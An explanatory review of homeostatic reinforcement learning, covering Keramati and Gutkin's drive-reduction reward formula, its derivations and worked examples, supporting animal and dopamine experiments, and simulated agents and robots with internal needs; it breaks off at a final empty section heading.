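# Homeostatic reinforcement learning: from Keramati and Gutkin's theory to artificial agents with internal drives

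## What is homeostatic reinforcement learning?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of how animals learn to look after their own bodies. It defines an outcome as rewarding to the extent that it brings internal variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, closer to their ideal values. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, then at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, proposed the theory in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Other researchers have since used the same definition of reward to build simulated agents and robots.

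### Regulation without learning, learning without needs

Homeostasis means keeping internal variables within the range a system needs to function. Classical models of homeostasis come from control theory and work like a thermostat. The body senses its internal state (interoception), compares each variable with an ideal value (the setpoint), and corrects any deviation. Some models add allostasis, which is regulation that acts on predicted needs before a deviation occurs. In either case, the correction is as simple as "go eat". These models don't cover how a hungry animal in an unfamiliar place finds out where the food is and which series of actions leads to it.

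Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from reward, covers exactly that. An agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and passes to a new state. Its policy is the rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

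V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. The agent learns these values by trial and error. After each step it computes a prediction error, r + γV(next state) − V(current state), which is positive when the outcome was better than expected. It then adjusts V(current state) by a small fraction of this error. Many neuroscientists think that short bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons signal this error.

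Reinforcement learning theory explains little about where reward comes from. As Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the model's designer fixes the reward in advance. It is often a constant, so a food pellet is worth the same to a starving rat as to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin see a circularity in saying that animals seek reward while defining reward as whatever animals seek. They therefore define reward in terms of the body's stability, which physiologists can measure.

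### Hull's drive-reduction theory

The idea that reward comes from meeting bodily needs is much older. The American psychologist Clark Hull set it out in *Principles of Behavior* (1943), and it dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. A university course text, *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, describes Hull's cycle. Deprivation creates a physiological need, which produces a psychological state called drive that pushes the animal to act. Eating lowers the drive almost at once, although the nutrients take much longer to reach the cells. This drop in drive is the reinforcer, and it strengthens the link between the situation and the response that came before. Hull defined the strength of a response as drive multiplied by habit strength, so even a well-trained rat does not run if it is not hungry.

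Hull later shifted the emphasis from the drive to the sensations that accompany it, such as stomach contractions. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), he made learning depend on "the diminution in the receptor discharge characteristic of a need". This helped explain why rats will learn a response for saccharin, which has no nutritional value, since anything that fills the stomach might quiet the contractions. Keramati and Gutkin address three other findings that were harder to explain.

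Homeostatic reinforcement learning can explain why animals act before they have any need. They eat and drink before a deficit develops, and they shiver at a signal that cold is coming, which pushes their temperature above normal. Acting early raises their drive, so a rule that rewards only immediate drive reduction should discourage it. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a small deviation now can be worthwhile if it prevents a larger one later. Yoshida and colleagues note that such behaviour looks allostatic even though the setpoint never moves.

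Another is the pull of secondary rewards, such as money or a light that predicts food. Keramati and Gutkin write that drive reduction could not explain why such things motivate. This is a little unfair to Hull, who stated in 1949, as a corollary to the postulate on primary reinforcement, that a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies reinforcement acquires the power to reinforce. The corollary has no formula for how strong the new reinforcer becomes, but in reinforcement learning that strength can be calculated from the prediction error. Suppose a light always comes on just before a meal worth 5. After enough meals, the value of the light approaches 5. If the animal then finds a lever that switches on the light, the first press produces no food and no drop in drive, but with γ = 0.9 it produces a prediction error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the animal begins to learn to press the lever. Whatever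 leads to the lever then gains value in the same way.

The third difficulty is that food is usually less rewarding when it bypasses the mouth. On Hull's original account it should be just as rewarding, because nutrients that enter through a vein or a stomach tube meet the need as well as a meal does. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes hungry rats that walked slowly to a place where they expected milk through a stomach tube but ran to a place where they could drink it. In some studies, rats would press a bar for stomach infusions only when a taste of saccharin came with them. Where rats did work for infusions alone, they earned only about 30% of their normal calories.

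Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain computes reward before digestion, using taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for the body. The animal has either learned or inherited this estimate. Injected food has no taste, so the estimate is zero and so is the reward. Saccharin tastes like sugar, so the brain overestimates its benefit and the animal finds it rewarding. The assumption also solves a timing problem. Digestion can take hours, which is too long for an animal to connect the benefit with the action that brought it, whereas dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately.

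However, the prediction that injected food has exactly zero reward is too strong. In the experiments of *Intravascular Food Reward* (2011), rats came to prefer the side paired with infusions of concentrated glucose into the jugular vein. A weaker solution was enough when it went into the hepatic portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver. According to the review *Learning of food preferences* (2021), the effect depends on the test, since portal glucose taught rats to prefer one drinking spout over another but not to prefer a flavoured drink without calories. The theory can accommodate these results if the estimate draws on sensors in the gut and liver as well as on the tongue and nose. It then predicts that injected food is less rewarding than eaten food, a weaker claim than the original but one that fits the evidence better.

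### The drive and the reward

Keramati and Gutkin turn Hull's verbal theory into two formulas. The internal state H is a list of the current values of all the regulated variables, h₁ to h_N: glucose, temperature, the concentration of the blood and so on. The setpoint H∗ lists their ideal values. The drive D is a single number that measures how far apart the two are:

D(H) = (Σ |h∗ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

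The drive is the m-th root of the sum of the variables' deviations from their ideal values, each raised to the power n. It is zero at the setpoint, where every variable has its ideal value, and grows in every direction away from that point. The exponents n and m are free parameters, and much of the theory's behaviour depends on them.

Now let an outcome, such as a meal, change the variables by the amounts K = (k₁, …, k_N), so that the internal state goes from H to H + K. The reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

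r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

If the outcome increases the drive, the reward is negative, or a punishment. To account for taste and smell, the formula uses the estimated K, while the body changes by the true K. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as the estimate is right on average, an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the setpoint.

The formula is simplified in at least two ways. It is symmetric, so two degrees too warm is as bad as two degrees too cold. It also has no weights, so the choice of units determines how much a gram of glucose counts relative to a degree of temperature.

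Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper cites similar earlier work by engineers. In 1994, Hugues Bersini punished a learning agent whenever its internal variables left a safe zone, and in 2006, George Konidaris and Andrew Barto generated reward from differences in drive. Keramati and Gutkin claim that their new contribution is the explicit function from physiology to motivation, which makes the proof possible.

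### A worked example

For an animal with two needs, food and water, and with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the two deficits. If the animal lacks only food, this reduces to the square of the food deficit.

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Units eaten | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
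| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Larger meals give more reward, up to the setpoint. A meal that overshoots the setpoint can give a negative reward. For example, eating three units at a deficit of 1 leaves the animal two units overfull and gives a reward of −3. Deprivation makes the same meal more rewarding, so one unit gives a reward of 5 at a deficit of 3 and 9 at a deficit of 5.

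Thirst lowers the reward of food. With a water deficit of 3 added, the unit of food that gave a reward of 5 gives only 2.9, because much of the drive now comes from the need for water, which eating doesn't reduce. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to what economists call complementary goods, like cake and coffee, where having one makes the other more valuable.

The reward is also concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before: 5, then 3, then 1. This makes the agent risk-averse. For example, an agent with a deficit of 3 might choose between two units for certain and a coin toss between one unit and three. Both options average two units of food, but the certain option is worth 8 and the toss is worth (5 + 9)/2 = 7.

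All four properties hold below the setpoint whenever n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. If n equals m, as in ordinary Euclidean distance (n = m = 2), a unit of food gives a hungry but otherwise satisfied animal a reward of exactly 1, however hungry it is. Deprivation and risk then make no difference as long as the animal stays below the setpoint. If m equals 1, the needs stop interacting. With n = 2 and m = 1, for example, the drive is a sum of squares, and the thirsty animal in the table would get 18 − 13 = 5 for its unit of food, the same as if it were not thirsty.

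The original papers contain some misprints. The 2014 paper gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, which is true only when there is a single variable; Yoshida and colleagues give the correct m = n = 2. The 2014 paper also prints the inequality for unrelated needs with the wrong sign, so that thirst would make food more rewarding, although its text describes the opposite effect. The 2025 review has the correct sign but swaps the letters of the two exponents.

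Earlier models also made reward depend on need, usually by multiplying the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that their formula reduces to a similar rule when outcomes are small, with reward roughly equal to the outcome times the slope of the drive. In the example, the slope at a food deficit of d is 2d, so this approximation gives a reward of 6 for one unit at a deficit of 3, close to the 5 given by the full formula. For three units at a deficit of 1, the approximation also gives 6, but the full formula gives −3. The multiplying rule cannot represent overeating, and it misses both risk aversion and the effect of thirst on the value of food. An experiment could distinguish the two models by offering a slightly hungry animal larger and larger portions and testing whether their value keeps rising in a straight line or turns down.

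Learning is harder when reward depends on the internal state. An agent that could observe only the outside world would receive a reward of 9 for a pellet when its deficit is 5, and −1 for the same pellet in the same corner when it is full, without being able to observe what had changed. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin therefore include the internal state in the agent's state, so that the policy depends on the body as well as the surroundings. The number of states then grows very fast. With three internal variables of ten levels each, for example, every location becomes a thousand states. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that this makes learning nearly impossible in practice unless the agent uses an approximation that exploits the structure of the problem.

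A model-based agent learns which outcome each action brings. When it becomes thirsty, it can put its new internal state into the reward formula and recalculate the value of each action. A model-free agent stores only a value for each action, learned in whatever internal state it was in at the time, so it has to relearn these values when its state changes.

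## Does seeking this reward keep a body stable, and does it explain animal behaviour?

### Why more reward means less deviation

Drive-reduction reward is positive when an agent's drive falls and negative when it rises. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that discounts future rewards does better by staying near its setpoint than by starving itself to collect a large reward for eating later.

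Call the starting drive D₀ and the drive after each later step D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. The discounted total reward is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, counts as a full cost in the first bracket and as a gain of γ times its size in the second, which leaves a net cost of (1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

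The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. The policy that earns the most reward therefore has the smallest discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, but the same algebra works for paths that never end if the drive stays bounded.

| Drive at each step | Rewards | Total with γ = 0.9 | Total with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
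| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, 6, 2, 0 | −2, 4, 2 | 3.22 | 4 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the direct path has a higher total discounted reward than the detour. With γ = 1, rises and falls in drive cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and last drives, and a detour that brings the animal close to death scores as well as the direct path. Keramati and Gutkin therefore argue that stability requires discounting. Discounting also leads them to predict that an animal offered two outcomes, one that lowers its drive and one that raises it by the same amount, will first take the one that lowers it.

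Discounting is necessary here only because the reward is a difference between two drives. An agent penalised at each step by an amount equal to its drive would prefer the direct path without any discounting, since the later drives add up to 2 on that path and 8 on the detour. One of eLife's reviewers objected that Keramati and Gutkin were solving a problem that only their own formalism creates, and that animals more plausibly discount the future because it is uncertain. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that their explanation was the only possible one.

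Another reviewer correctly noted that the definition of drive already contains the conclusion. The proof therefore establishes only that an animal with this reward would protect its body. Experiments are needed to find out whether real animals have this reward.

### A cap on reward, and the price of death

Keramati and Gutkin do not spell out some further consequences that are easy to derive. The drive is never negative, so an agent's total reward can never exceed its starting drive. An agent that starts with a drive of 25 can earn at most 25, and one that starts at its setpoint can earn at most zero. An agent that gets a fixed reward for each pellet has no such limit. The limit holds only if every change in drive counts, including the slow rise in hunger as the body burns energy. If only meals counted, the agent could repeatedly grow hungry without penalty and collect a reward for eating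 again.

The identity also connects the theory to reward shaping, a technique in which a programmer adds a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Yoshida and colleagues credit this connection to a 2024 paper from Yoshida's group. If H′ is the next internal state, the reward splits into two parts:

D(H) − D(H′) = [D(H) − γD(H′)] − (1 − γ)D(H′)

The discounted sum of the bracketed part is always D₀, whatever the agent does, so this part is a potential-based shaping bonus, with −D as the potential. The rest is a penalty of (1 − γ) times the next drive. Homeostatic reward therefore has the same best policy as a plain penalty for being away from the setpoint, but the immediate feedback differs. With γ = 0.9, a hungry animal whose bite lowers its drive from 25 to 16 gets an immediate reward of 9. Under the plain penalty, the same bite would score −1.6, which is good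 only compared with the −2.5 for not eating.

Rewarding reductions in drive does not in itself penalise death. If an episode ends at death and no further reward follows, dying at drive D scores the same as staying at D forever, because a constant drive also brings no reward. Starving to death therefore scores the same as endless starvation, but an agent that dies with all its needs met, for example by walking off a cliff, loses nothing. It even scores higher than an agent that survives with unmet needs. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at its setpoint and then lives with a drive of 1 at every later step totals −1, while one that dies at the setpoint totals 0. To give a sated agent a reason to stay alive, the designer has to add a penalty for dying or treat bodily damage as another regulated variable.

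### The 2014 simulations

The reviewer who questioned discounting also pointed out that a body cannot recover from reaching 45°C, so an animal can't learn from experience that such states are bad. Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation of a single internal variable whose setpoint is 0. The agent starts at 30 and moves one unit up or down on each trial, at first at random. A long run of outward steps is unlikely (ten in a row has about a one in a thousand chance), and each outward step brings a small punishment that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million trials, the agent never went beyond 40. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61.

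If the survival limit had been 50, at least one of those agents would have died. The boundary also appeared with γ = 0 and γ = 1, so it doesn't depend on discounting, but it does depend on the assumption that each action moves the state by one unit. When an animal eats a poisonous berry or falls through ice, its internal state changes a lot in one step, with no milder experience to learn from first.

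Two other simulations reproduce animal data. In a 1980 experiment, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The cooling gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's agent chooses at the cue between producing heat and doing nothing. Producing heat keeps its temperature closer to normal over the next 24 hours and so earns more reward. The average of 500 simulated agents shows both the growing tolerance to ethanol and the rise above normal temperature when the ethanol is withheld.

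The second experiment, by McFarland in 1969, used thirsty pigeons that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water by mouth to one group and through a stomach tube to the other. The first group's pecking at the yellow key rose and then fell, while the second group never took up pecking it. In the model, pecking rises as the agent learns what the key does and falls as it approaches its setpoint. A standard reinforcement learning model with a fixed reward produces only the rise, and a purely homeostatic model produces only the fall. However, Keramati and Gutkin assumed the stomach-tube result by setting the estimated benefit of untasted water to zero.

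A reviewer suspected that the results came from tuning the parameters. Keramati and Gutkin replied that they had fitted each model to the first part of an experiment and used the same values for the rest. For ethanol, they fitted the eight training days and then predicted the days without ethanol. For water, they fitted the pecking and then predicted that birds would stop after the same total amount of water however it was delivered, as McFarland had found. These checks are fair but mild, because all the data were already published and any model in which the cue comes to trigger heating will predict that body temperature overshoots when no ethanol follows.

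### Salt, water and dopamine

Much of the later work concerns salt. Rats normally avoid very salty water but seek it out when they lack sodium, so an experimenter can switch the reward on and off in the same animal. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) models a 2018 experiment by Fortin and Roitman in which sodium-depleted rats could drink from two bottles for ten minutes. Fourteen rats could choose between sodium chloride and potassium chloride, and fifteen between sodium chloride and lithium chloride. Lithium tastes like sodium to a rat but doesn't restore its sodium. Duriez and colleagues adjusted six parameters until potassium made up about a tenth of what the simulated rats drank, as it had for the real rats.

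They then compared the model's prediction errors with existing dopamine recordings. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) had given sodium-depleted rats ten infusions of salt solution into the mouth and found a larger dopamine response to the first five than to the last five. The model's prediction error similarly fell as the simulated rats took in sodium. The model also matched the 2018 recordings, in which sodium and lithium triggered dopamine release but potassium did not.

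A model fitted to drinking also fits dopamine recordings, which supports the theory, but the test was not very demanding. Duriez and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the model and the recordings, but with five or six rats per group, a large difference could go unnoticed. They also scaled the largest response to 1 in both the model and the data, so the two could differ only in the size of the other responses relative to the largest. The match for lithium follows from the assumption that it tastes the same as sodium.

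One testable prediction of the model is that depleted rats offered only lithium salt will drink it at first, then stop as they learn that it doesn't help. Lithium also makes rats ill, so an experimenter would have to rule out illness as the reason they stopped.

*Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) models an animal with two needs, water and sodium. The model reproduced the choices of mice that lacked one, both or neither, including thirsty mice's tendency to drink some salt water as well as plain water. It also reproduced the finding that a constant salty taste during a test reduced how much salt water the mice drank, while salt infused into the stomach beforehand had little effect.

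Both models learn only from the immediate reward of each drink, which amounts to setting γ to 0, so they test the definition of reward but not the claim that seeking it keeps a body stable in the long run.

Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explain why an animal that has learned to dislike a cue for strong salt can start to like it as soon as it lacks sodium, without any new learning. The rival theory of incentive salience can easily explain this, because it multiplies a cue's learned value by the animal's current need. Keramati and Gutkin argue that incentive salience cannot explain the ethanol experiment, because a rat that isn't yet cold has no current need to multiply by. A model-based agent, which recalculates values when its needs change, could reproduce both results. The instant switch is therefore evidence against model-free learning more than against homeostatic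 reward.

In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in mice that were short of water, then short of salt, then short of water again. They gave the mice single drops of water or salt water. When the mice were thirsty, the neurons' activity rose in response to water. It rose briefly in response to strong salt water and then fell below its baseline. When the same mice lacked salt, the pattern reversed, and plain water suppressed the neurons. This is good evidence that dopamine follows need in both directions, as the theory requires. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, also found that the size of dopamine neurons' responses to cues for food and water depends on the animal's needs.

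Ozawa and colleagues' model matches their recordings only qualitatively, and a single reward value cannot describe a response that first rises and then falls. They also cite an experiment in which artificially stimulating dopamine neurons made salt-deprived mice consume less salt, which is hard to explain if the stimulation acts as extra reward.

The recordings also bear on Keramati and Gutkin's prediction that large outcomes lose value once they overshoot the setpoint. In Ozawa and colleagues' model, a thirsty mouse gets a small positive prediction error from 300 millimolar salt water and a negative one from 750 millimolar salt water. But a thirsty mouse already has enough sodium, so this tests only the fall in value, not the rise that should come before it.

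Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, studied how an animal learns what a drink will do for its body by separating the drink's taste from its later effect. According to Medical Xpress' *Mouse study shows dopamine released in brain* (2022), the mice chose between two bottles of pure water, and the researchers put a little salt into the gut whenever a mouse drank from the second one. After several sessions the mice preferred the first bottle, but they did not learn this preference if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank.

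This supports the idea that animals correct their estimate of a drink based on how it affects the body. However, in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, dopamine signals reward at the moment of tasting, whereas Grove and colleagues found many dopamine neurons that track hydration tens of minutes after drinking. The theory needs such a slow signal to correct the estimate, but Keramati and Gutkin didn't originally specify where in the brain it comes from.

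### Overeating and cocaine

eLife at first rejected Keramati and Gutkin's paper. One of the journal's editors had objected that people overeat and take drugs, neither of which looks like homeostasis. In the revised paper, they added a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Even at the setpoint, where another bite increases the drive, the bonus can make eating worthwhile. If the drive is the square of the deviation, a bonus of T per bite of size K has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K, which is one unit when T = 2 and K = 1. In the simulations, agents with palatable food settled above their setpoint and ate more in total than agents with ordinary food of the same nutritional content.

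On its own, this formula does little more than describe overeating, because Keramati and Gutkin choose T to produce that behaviour. It does make the testable prediction that equally tasty food should cause a larger overshoot if it contains fewer calories. But it also implies that cutting each bite in half doubles the overshoot, unless T shrinks with the bite. The bonus T also removes the cap on reward, because an agent that keeps burning energy can collect it repeatedly.

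The account of cocaine does better. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, a 2021 textbook chapter, sorts earlier models of addiction into economic, homeostatic and reinforcement learning models. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017), Keramati, Durand and colleagues combine the last two. They assume that cocaine is rewarding because it quickly raises an internal variable, possibly related to the background level of dopamine, towards its setpoint. Each dose also raises the setpoint a little, and abstinence slowly lowers it again.

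This explains why rats with one hour of access to cocaine per session kept their intake steady, while rats with six hours gradually increased theirs to a level 200% higher. After one hour of use, the setpoint has time to recover before the next session, but after six hours it does not. Keramati and colleagues reproduce this and several other published results with a single set of parameter values.

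They also predicted that if rats differ in their setpoints, those with higher ones would start working for the drug at smaller doses and reach higher maximum rates of use. Their reanalysis of published data from 17 rats found this relationship (p < 0.01).

The other test required a new experiment. Keramati and Gutkin had predicted in 2014 that a sudden cut in the size of a reward would cause a brief burst of responding. In their model, a rat that expects a full dose waits until its level is low enough for that dose to bring it back to the setpoint. If it then gets only an eighth of the dose, it has to press several times in quick succession to reach the setpoint. In earlier homeostatic models of cocaine use, the rat presses as soon as its level dips below the setpoint, so it never has a shortfall to make up. Keramati and colleagues tested 21 rats in two-hour sessions, cutting the dose from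 1 to 0.125 milligrams halfway through. The first two intervals between doses after the cut were significantly shorter than the later ones, as predicted.

This is the clearest case of a prediction that came before its data. The result rules out the earlier models, but homeostatic reward isn't the only remaining explanation. Animals also press more for a while when a reward stops altogether, which a reviewer of the 2014 paper attributed to their still expecting it. The same expectation could explain why they press more when a reward shrinks. The size of the burst could distinguish the two explanations, because on the homeostatic account the rat should slow down once it has made up the shortfall.

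The bonus for palatable food and the moving setpoint are both additions to the theory, but only the moving setpoint has led to a successful new prediction. Other additions show how easily the theory can be adjusted to fit opposite results. In *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024) multiply the sensed deviation from the setpoint by a new parameter. The simulated agent eats less when this parameter is low and more when it is high, which matches the two appetite patterns that psychiatrists see in depression. Until someone measures the parameter separately in patients, the model can fit either change in appetite.

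### Rewards without a setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin state that their theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system in the body. They call extending it to other rewards, such as novelty and company, a key challenge. They also accept that animals sometimes give up their own stability for their offspring.

Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic. They point to recent evidence that the hypothalamus, the brain region that regulates hunger and temperature, also tracks how much social contact an animal has had. They also cite a proposal that people set themselves financial goals that work like setpoints. The first idea fits the theory's approach, because researchers can look for the regulating circuit without first watching what the animal chooses. But if the only evidence for a financial setpoint is that people seek money, the explanation is circular, which is the problem the theory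 set out to avoid.

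## What have artificial agents with internal drives learned to do?

The designer of an artificial agent writes its setpoints into the program, so the only open question is what behaviour they produce. Researchers who study animals also have to discover the setpoints.

Engineers gave robots drives well before deep learning. Konidaris and Barto's 2006 agent gave extra weight to needs whose resources were hard to reach. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes robots whose drives affect behaviour only once they pass a threshold.

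### How to build an agent with needs

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal to balance two nutrients. Their agent has all the usual parts of a homeostatic reinforcement learning agent.

The first part is the agent's body, which has two internal variables, red and blue, each with a setpoint of 0. Both fall by 0.00015 per time step of 0.05 seconds. If the agent never eats, they fall from 0 to −1 in about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes, and it dies. It also dies if it overeats and a variable rises above +1.

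The second part is an environment where the agent can replenish its nutrients. The agent lives in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls, and it eats a ball by getting close to it. Each ball adds 0.1 to the matching nutrient, enough to last about 33 seconds.

The third part is a neural network. At each step it receives 27 numbers describing the animal's posture and joints, 40 for the distance to the nearest balls in different directions, and two for the internal nutrient levels. It outputs a torque for each of the animal's eight joints, so the agent has to learn to walk before it can forage.

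The last part is the reward, which is 100 times the fall in drive. The drive is the sum of the two squared deviations. When red is at −0.3, a red ball gives a reward of 5, and each step without food gives about −0.009 as red falls further. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, then adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues describe homeostasis as the agent's sole motive, but their reward also includes small penalties for leaning over and using torque. They chose the setpoints, the decay rates, the value of each ball and the limits at which the agent dies.

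### What the four-legged agent learned

The agent learned to walk to the food and to choose the colour of food it was short of. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues then tested it on a problem that biologists use to study insects. If every available food has the wrong balance of two nutrients, an animal must eat too much of one, too little of the other, or both. Some animals get as close as they can to the ideal intake of both nutrients, some eat until the excess of one equals the shortfall of the other, and some regulate one and ignore the other.

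The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns, but each pattern needed a different metabolism. To get an animal that ignores red, for example, the designers held its red level constant, which is the same as removing red from the drive, so the result is unsurprising. In a more informative second experiment, they kept one metabolism and raised blue's weight in the drive in stages, from equal to red's to sixteen times as large. Behaviour shifted gradually from the first pattern towards the third, so a designer can tune the compromise by changing the weights.

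The tests were short for a paper with "long-term" in its title. Each lasted 8,000 steps, only a fifth longer than an agent that starts at its setpoint can survive without eating. The averages also exclude agents that died during the test.

During the tests, balls of both colours contained the same mixture of nutrients. When that mixture was mostly red nutrient, agents short of blue kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do in training, and took in far too much red. The agents could not learn that colour no longer indicated a ball's contents, because the network's weights were fixed during testing.

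*Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) proposes combining homeostasis with meta-reinforcement learning, in which training produces a network that can adapt to new conditions. Homeostatic agents suit this method because they already receive their internal state as input. A network with memory can compare that state before and after an action, work out whether the action helped, and change its behaviour without changing its weights. For example, it could detect that a blue ball had barely raised its blue level.

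### Choosing the reward

Drive reduction is one of several ways to define reward for a homeostatic agent. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared the definitions from earlier studies in an agent with continuous motor control, and drive reduction performed best. *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) reached the same result. It also found that agents learned faster when the network had an attention mechanism that switched behaviour according to the internal state.

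Part of the advantage of rewarding drive reduction may come from how death affects the agent's score. A penalty for the current drive stops when the agent dies, so an agent that expects its drive to stay high can improve its score by dying early. If the agent is instead rewarded for reducing its drive, it scores no better by starving to death than by starving indefinitely.

Other agents trained with deep learning, including the one in Yoshida's *Homeostatic agent for general environment* (2017), have learned behaviour that depends on their internal state. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi applied the approach to robotics in *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024).

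### Bodies in continuous time

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its setpoint could stay there by doing nothing. The discount factor also counts actions, regardless of how long each one takes. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, removed both limitations. Their agent's body changes all the time, and reward is the rate at which the drive falls at each moment. The proof that seeking reward means staying near the setpoint carries over:

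total discounted reward = D₀ + ln(γ) × (total discounted drive)

The term ln(γ) replaces −(1 − γ) from the step-by-step version, and the two are almost equal when γ = 0.99 (−0.01005 and −0.01).

Laurencon and colleagues' 2021 agent moves around a closed two-dimensional space with a different resource at each of several fixed points. Muscle fatigue stops it first from running and then from walking, and enough sleep fatigue leaves sleeping as its only option. One network learns how the agent's body and position respond to each action, and another estimates future drive. After training, the second network predicted less future drive near whichever resource the agent lacked, so the agent had learned where to go for each need. Laurencon and colleagues did not compare it with any other agent.

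*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with two resources, whose setpoints are 1 and 2. The agent started with very little of either, and its levels at first fell below zero, which would have killed it if the model had a death rule. In a run of 6,000 iterations it began to reach the first setpoint, and in a run of 8,000 it also approached the second. In runs of up to 14,000 iterations, both levels stayed close to their setpoints.

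The designers made the task much easier by letting this agent reach any resource it can see with a single action, so it doesn't have to learn that part of the route. Laurencon and colleagues report that about 30% of its actions were exploratory, as expected from the 0.3 probability they had set for random actions.

Neither experiment tests whether an agent prepares for a need it doesn't have yet. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports such planning in simulated foragers, which stocked up when resources were sparse. Their designers minimised a combination of homeostatic errors and movement, using optimal control in simple worlds and evolutionary algorithms in larger ones. The result suggests that this objective can produce planning, but it doesn't show whether an agent would learn to plan by trial and error.

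### One learner for all needs, or one for each

All the agents described so far have a single learner that receives one combined reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has a separate learner for each need and combines their estimates of each action's value.

The simplest way to combine the learners is to add up their values. Suppose an animal can go to an orchard, a river, or a marsh, and the marsh has a little food and a little water. The hunger learner values the three places at 5, 0 and 3, and the thirst learner values them at 0, 4 and 3. Neither learner ranks the marsh first, but it has the highest total, so the animal goes there.

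If the drive is a sum with one term for each need, as in the four-legged agent, the separate rewards add up to the combined reward, and for any fixed policy the separate values add up to the single learner's value. Splitting the learner therefore changes what each network has to learn, but not how good a policy is. The hunger learner can largely ignore water, while a single learner has to estimate the value of every combination of hunger and thirst.

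The split has two drawbacks. A drive in which thirst lowers the reward of food, like the one in the worked example with n = 4 and m = 2, doesn't divide into one term per need. And under the most common learning rule, each learner's estimate of future reward is too high, because it is calculated as if that learner alone would choose all later actions.

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues compared the two designs in simulations where agents had to keep several physiological variables stable. Agents with a separate learner for each need met their needs much better overall across a variety of environments.

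The title attributes the result to better exploration, which separate learners could produce because the most urgent need tends to decide the next action. When thirst becomes urgent, the agent leaves the food it knows and crosses ground that the hunger learner would never have chosen, and the hunger learner can learn from what the agent finds there. A single learner that has settled into a routine may leave it only when the designer adds random actions, as Laurencon and colleagues did.

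### Agents that share each other's needs

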